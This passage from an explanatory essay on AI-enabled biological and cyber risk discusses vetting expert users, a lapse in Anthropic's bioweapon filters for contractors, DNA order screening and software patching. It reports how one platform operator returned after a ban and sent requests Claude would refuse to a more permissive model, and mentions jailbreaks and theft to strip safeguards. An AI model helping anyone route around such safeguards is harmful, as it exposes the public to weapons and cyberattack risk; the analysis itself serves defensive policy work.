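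If experts are the greater concern, this arrangement gives the least restricted model to the people best able to misuse it. The researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed a credentials check. Companies would have to vet the purpose of the work as well as the person's training, and keep monitoring people after approving them. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them instead of to the whole organisation.

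Vetting also helps only if it covers everyone with access. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from contractors' chats with the company's models for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its February risk rating.

A single company cannot keep determined researchers away from AI. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists, the platform's operator was back within days. The operator had also set up the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model.

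Model theft is also a greater concern with well-resourced teams than with novices. When Anthropic revised its security rules in 2025, it reasoned that the danger from novices came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. A well-resourced team might well try to steal a model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic therefore recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security for models that reach CB-2, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels.

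### DNA screening and software patching

Some safeguards work whichever AI model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks should be especially effective against novices, who depend on suppliers and have no obvious reason to order such material. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. A well-enforced check could remain the hardest step even if AI made the others easier.

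Screening needs to be more demanding to stop experts. A scientist in a relevant field may pass the customer check, and a new design may not resemble anything on a list of known threats. Suppliers would have to judge what a sequence is likely to do as well as what it looks like. AI companies can test whether their models make screening easier to evade. On Anthropic's test of this ability, Mythos Preview did worse than two of the company's earlier models, so a model that is better at biology in general isn't always better at evading screening.

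Patching, or fixing software flaws and installing the fixes, has the same advantage. The National Cyber Security Centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. If the main problem is a large number of less skilled attackers, the priority is to install existing fixes everywhere, including in small organisations that attackers used to overlook. Organisations will also have to install fixes faster, because criminals now use AI to exploit published flaws before everyone has patched them.

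Existing fixes don't protect anyone from a flaw that only the attacker knows about. If experts, or people with the strongest models, are the main threat, defenders have to find such flaws first. To help them do this, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software before making models of similar ability more widely available.
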